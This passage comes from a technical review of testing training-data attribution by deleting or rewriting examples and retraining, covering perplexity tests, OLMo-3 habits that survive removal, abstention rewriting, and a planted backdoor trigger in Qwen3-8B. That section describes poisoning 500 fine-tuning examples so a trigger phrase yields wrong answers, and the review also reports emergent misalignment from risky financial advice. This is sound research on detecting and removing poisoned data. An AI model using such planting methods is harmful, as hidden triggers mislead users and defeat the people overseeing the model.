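where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a two-token text gets probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. Removing helpful texts should raise it, as in the GPT-2 test of LoGra.

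For a behavior such as refusing dangerous requests, the outcome is usually a rate or an average score over a set of questions, with a second language model judging the answers. For image generators, the outcome is the similarity between the images the model generates before and after the removal.

Seed noise largely cancels out of such averages, as it does with average margins. But perplexity has no value at which a prediction becomes wrong, so data support is undefined. It is also harder to judge whether a change is large. A rise in perplexity from 19.66 to 19.72 means little until we know how much random removal changes perplexity and how much it varies between training runs.

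### One removal set for many queries

The classifier tests deleted a separate set of training examples for each query. With large language models, this quickly requires too many training runs to be practical. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in one case with 2,000 mathematics problems, six removal budgets and three seeds. Separate deletions for each problem would have taken 2,000 × 6 × 3 = 36,000 fine-tuning runs per attribution method. They instead added up each training example's scores over all 2,000 problems and deleted the examples with the highest totals, which took 18 runs per method.

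Using one removal set for many questions, instead of a separate set for each, changes what the test measures. Suppose that each of 100 questions has its own five training texts, and its answer flips only when all five are removed. Removing each question's five texts in a separate test flips all 100 answers. Removing a shared set of 50 texts can flip at most ten, however accurate the attribution scores are.

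Summing scores across queries also favours examples that help many queries slightly. A text that adds 0.01 to the score of each of 100 questions has a total of 1.0, so it ranks above a text that adds 0.8 to only one question. Yet deleting the second text may be more likely to flip an answer. A shared set works best when all the queries rely on the same examples, as when an experimenter has planted a single cause.

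### Two tests from 2025

In *ALinFiK*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a removal test on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, using WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method trains a 110-million-parameter BERT to predict which texts would get the highest gradient scores, so it can score the whole dataset in about five minutes, compared with 38.5 hours for LoGra. For each method, they removed the top-ranked 10% of the training texts, retrained the model five times with different seeds and averaged the perplexity. RapidIn, in the table below, compresses gradients before comparing them.

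| Texts removed | Perplexity | Rise over full data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.660 | – |
| Random 10% | 19.679 | 0.019 |
| BM25 | 19.681 | 0.021 |
| LoGra | 19.708 | 0.048 |
| RapidIn | 19.715 | 0.055 |
| ALinFiK | 19.717 | 0.056 |

The largest rise in perplexity is 0.3% of the original value, and random removal produces a third of that rise. Differences this small can still be reliable if training runs vary very little. With five runs per method, a gap between two averages is at least twice its standard error if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.8 times the gap. That limit is about 0.03 for the gap of 0.037 between ALinFiK and random removal, 0.007 for the gap between ALinFiK and LoGra, and 0.001 for the gap between ALinFiK and RapidIn.

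The first condition is plausible, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The last is a strong assumption. The table is reasonable evidence that the three gradient-based rankings beat random removal and keyword search, but it is not a sound basis for ranking ALinFiK above RapidIn. It also provides little evidence of how well any of them would do on single queries, since the same removal set was used for the entire test set.

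DAUNCE, the method in the other 2025 test, makes 100 slightly different copies of the model and records the loss of every training example and every query on each copy. If the losses of a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together across the copies, the example gets a high score for that query. The group tested this on two tasks, each with 20,000 training examples:

- **Mathematics.** They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, deleted 500 to 3,000 examples (2.5% to 15%), and counted how many of 2,000 previously solved problems the model now got wrong. DAUNCE's deletions did more damage than LoGra's throughout.
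- **Following instructions.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, deleted 5,000 to 17,500 examples (25% to 87.5%), and used 200 test questions. LoGra was slightly ahead at 5,000 deletions and DAUNCE was well ahead at larger budgets.

These differences look larger than those in the perplexity test, but without a random-removal baseline we can't tell how much of the damage comes from having less data. That share must be considerable when only 2,500 of 20,000 examples remain. The group chose large removal budgets for the second task because the methods hardly differed below 5,000 deletions. At the largest budgets, the test is closer to measuring which examples a model can be trained on than which ones caused its answers.

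### Behaviours that survive removal in OLMo-3

Rosser and Lee reported a much more discouraging result in a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They tested whether deleting the responsible documents could remove an unwanted habit from a chatbot. They started with OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, after mid-training, a stage that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the model's public fine-tuning data. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged.

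The experiment covered seven behaviours that had appeared after fine-tuning: heavy use of bold text and other formatting, both-sides framing, references to ethical frameworks, politically liberal answers, answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. Each behaviour had its own set of 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a written rubric.

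Four kinds of method ranked the documents for each behaviour. The first was EK-FAC influence, and the second compared how fine-tuning shifted the network's activations on each document with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The third was a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to separate strong examples of the behaviour from weak ones. In the fourth, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read and scored every document.

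Rosser and Lee deleted the top-ranked 10% of documents, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after deleting the same number at random. For six of the seven behaviours, deleting the top-ranked documents generally did no better than random deletion. Deleting the documents selected by the probe did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly, and the model scored like an untuned one on everything else. For both-sides framing, they also deleted documents in steps, using the language-model judge to select them, and the behaviour declined at the same rate as under random deletion.

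The result for validating feelings is the most striking. Only 50 documents, about 0.2% of the total, contain "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". A removal set of 2,500 could easily hold all of them, yet the model still told users that their feelings were valid just as often. However, the judge may have missed some obvious candidates, because it was told to ignore a document's topic and look for signs of compliance, deference and hedging.

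Rosser and Lee tested bold text more directly by stripping every double asterisk, the mark for bold, from the training documents. The share of answers with bold text still didn't fall. They also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Six behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker.

Refusal was the exception, because deleting the documents that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it. Training on code alone didn't produce refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of refusal documents to the coding data, refusal rose above its level in the model trained without the top 10%.

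They also checked that their methods could find a cause when one existed. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to remove half of the data.

| Removed (6,000 of 12,000) | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
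| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 18.7% |
| Random examples | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |
| All the risky advice | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, which makes their failure on the six behaviours more informative. EK-FAC influence doesn't pass this check, because its lead of 1.8 points over random removal is about one standard error with 800 answers per model. It removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method did but left twice as many misaligned answers, so it matters which examples remain as well as how many.

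The control was easier than the main experiment because half of its data was harmful, the harmful examples all came from one source, and the budget was large enough to remove all of them. The fine-tuned OLMo-3 gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the fully trained version. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often gave fewer usable answers too, so a drop in a behaviour's score may simply mean that the model has become worse at holding a conversation.

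### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether rankings fail removal tests because they pick the wrong examples or because deleting the right ones has little effect. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC influence to rank the training examples by their effect on abstention across 300 such questions. They called the top 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) "helpful", since these should encourage abstention, and the bottom 1,600 "harmful".

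They then retrained each model with one of these sets deleted, counted twice, or rewritten. Rewriting kept the user's question but replaced the answer with either a refusal, such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer", or a statement of willingness to help. As a control, they did the same to random sets of equal size. All runs used the training data in the same order.

Deleting and double-counting examples had unstable effects that weren't reliably better than those from the random sets and sometimes went the wrong way. Changing the budget to 800 or 3,200 examples produced no consistent trend. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after rewriting with refusals.

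| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Every model abstained more when the examples were selected by influence score, so the rankings were related to abstention behavior. The models also abstained more often on answerable questions, though their overall accuracy stayed close to the original.

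A second experiment, on OLMo2-7B, examined refusal of harmful requests. The original model averaged 0.81 over five benchmarks of such requests, where higher is safer. The average fell to 0.79 after deleting the "helpful" examples and to 0.77 after deleting random ones. Random deletion reduced the score more on all five benchmarks. Rewriting the "helpful" examples with compliant answers lowered the average to 0.46, compared with 0.55 for random examples. Rewriting mattered far more than selection here, since changing 1,600 random answers produced nearly three quarters of the drop caused by changing the "helpful" ones.

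Rewriting examples gives the model something new to learn, as mislabelling does in image classifiers, whereas deletion only removes information. Luo and colleagues do not treat their rewriting results as confirmation of the influence scores, which predict the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. The scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but the deletion results give little reason to believe that these examples originally caused the model to abstain.

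### A planted trigger in Qwen3-8B

Removing training examples can greatly change a language model's behaviour when a small set of them is solely responsible for it. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions and planted a trigger in 500 of them. If a question came from a "Review Set" and mentioned a "calibration protocol", the training answer was wrong. Another 500 examples mentioned the protocol in a different context and kept the right answer, so an attribution method couldn't succeed by matching the phrase alone.

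The trained model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions with the full trigger. For each attribution method, the group deleted the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained with three seeds. LESS, listed in the table, is a gradient method designed to select fine-tuning data. The ± figures show the spread over seeds where it was large.

| Ranking | Share of the planted examples removed | Planted answer given after retraining |
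| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11% | 81% |
| TRAK, answer logit | 20% | 81% |
| LESS, answer margin | 24% | 80% |
| Representation similarity | 49% (± 20) | 57% (± 41) |
| TracIn, loss on whole response | 50% (± 20) | 56% (± 35) |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5% |
| All planted examples | 100% | 5% |

The rows for TracIn differ only in the quantity being attributed. Each response consists of an explanation followed by an answer letter, and only the letter is wrong in the planted examples. Averaging the loss over the whole response mostly measures how well the model predicts the explanation. Attributing the logit of the answer letter instead focuses on the part that the trigger changes. Li and colleagues conclude that a method can look bad because the experimenter chose the wrong quantity to attribute. However, TRAK and LESS did badly with all four quantities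 the researchers tried.

Deleting TRAK's top-ranked examples left the trigger fully effective in this language model. The result is also relevant to the planted patches in CIFAR-10, where TRAK failed to find the responsible images but nobody retrained the network without the images TRAK ranked highest.

The relation between the second and third columns is far from linear. Removing a quarter of the planted examples changes almost nothing, because the model learns the trigger just as well from the remaining 380 or so. Removing three quarters eliminates the trigger. In between, the result depends heavily on the training run. TRAK therefore gets the same result as random choice in a removal test at this one budget, although it found nearly twice as many planted examples. Testing several budgets would show whether a partly correct ranking can eliminate the trigger with more deletions.

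Seed noise can also make an attribution method look better than it is. LESS with the whole-response loss removed only 11% of the planted examples, but the average rate still fell to 62%, with a spread of 29 points. One of the three models probably failed to learn the trigger, and someone who had trained only that model would have concluded that LESS worked.

### Image generators

Tests on diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, tend to show clearer effects. In the experiment by Serrà and colleagues described earlier, the best method scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, and a score of 0.5 would mean it did no better than random removal. That gap is far more convincing than a difference of a few hundredths of a point of perplexity.

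This design makes the effect of removal easier to detect. Each picture has its own removal set, so the effect isn't averaged over hundreds of unrelated queries. Removing random images also changes the regenerated pictures very little, so little background variation obscures the effect of removing the chosen images.

A change in a picture can be measured in more than one way, so the order of the methods can depend on the measure, as it did on MS COCO. A large change also doesn't show that the removed images supplied what people would recognise as the picture's subject or style.

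Some tests on image generators give less clear results. Retraining a generator with a different seed often changes which cluster of training images matters most, as in the flow-matching experiment described earlier.

### Why the effects are often weak

Fine-tuning limits what removal can do, because deleting the entire fine-tuning set still leaves the original model with everything it had already learned. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers present both sides after full fine-tuning, and 52% do so after fine-tuning on code alone. Deleting the documents most relevant to this behavior should then lower the rate by about 8 points at most. With 100 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so even a perfect ranking would be hard to tell from a random one.

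This is probably the main reason for the OLMo-3 results. If training on code is enough to bring out both-sides framing, the model must have been close to it already. Rosser and Lee suggest that mid-training had given OLMo-3 one or more assistant-like characters with many habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. The experiment with bold text also supports this, since documents without bold text can't directly teach a model to use it. When Rosser and Lee began the unfinetuned model's answers with the word "Okay", or kept only the answers that read like an assistant's, its behaviour moved towards that of the fine-tuned model. Refusal, the behaviour that removal could reduce, didn't increase with the "Okay" opening.

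Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the experiment with a version of OLMo-3 from before mid-training. Removal then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at the 10% budget, and training on a narrow slice of the data reproduced the behaviours less fully. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had supplied much of the behaviour. But removal still had only a modest effect, and this explanation fits validating feelings poorly, because their tests suggest that the mid-trained model did learn that behaviour from fine-tuning, yet deletion still failed to remove it.

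Redundancy may account for that case. The 90% of documents that remain may include many in which a distressed user gets a warm response without the word "valid", and these could teach the same habit. The planted trigger shows how strong this effect can be even when every relevant example is known. Rosser and Lee also consider a more extreme version, in which every document, including the coding problems, contributes a little to the behaviour. Their code-only experiment can't rule this out, but the results from before mid-training count somewhat against it. If it were true, the same coding problems should have taught the earlier model the behaviours just as well.

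Poor attribution scores explain some of the failures but not all of them. TRAK and LESS missed most of the planted examples in the Qwen3-8B test, and EK-FAC influence barely beat random removal in the test with risky financial advice. But the language-model judge found 97% of that advice, and removing the examples it picked still didn't eliminate six of the OLMo-3 behaviours. In the abstention experiment, rewriting the examples selected by EK-FAC influence was unusually effective, so its ranking can't have been arbitrary.

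A score can also accurately estimate a different quantity from the one that the removal test measures. Li and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, where they could compute each quantity almost exactly. The ranking of training examples by the effect of removing them had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by the effect of a tiny increase in weight, but 0.77 with the ranking by the effect of a large increase. Changing the outcome from the query's loss to its logit mattered more, giving a correlation of 0.41. A mismatch of this kind may have weakened Luo and colleagues' deletion results, because their scores predicted the probability of short, scripted refusals, while their test counted abstentions in freely written answers.

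Removing too few documents is the least convincing explanation for the OLMo-3 results. Deleting a quarter of the documents made little difference, and training on code alone removes every document of any other kind. The question is more open for the abstention experiment, where the largest removal budget was 5%. With the planted trigger, the effect was absent at one budget and complete at a larger one. But random removal also does more damage as the budget grows, so a larger budget helps only if removing the top-ranked examples does more damage than removing the same number at random.

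Fine-tuning a model on unrelated data before running the removal test would distinguish some of these explanations with little compute. One run per seed shows roughly how far the outcome could fall if every relevant example were removed. If it hardly falls, the model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning, and no ranking can do well on the test. If it falls a long way but removing the top-ranked examples still has no effect, the remaining explanations are redundancy in the data and poor attribution scores. Planting a known cause in the same data can help to distinguish these two.
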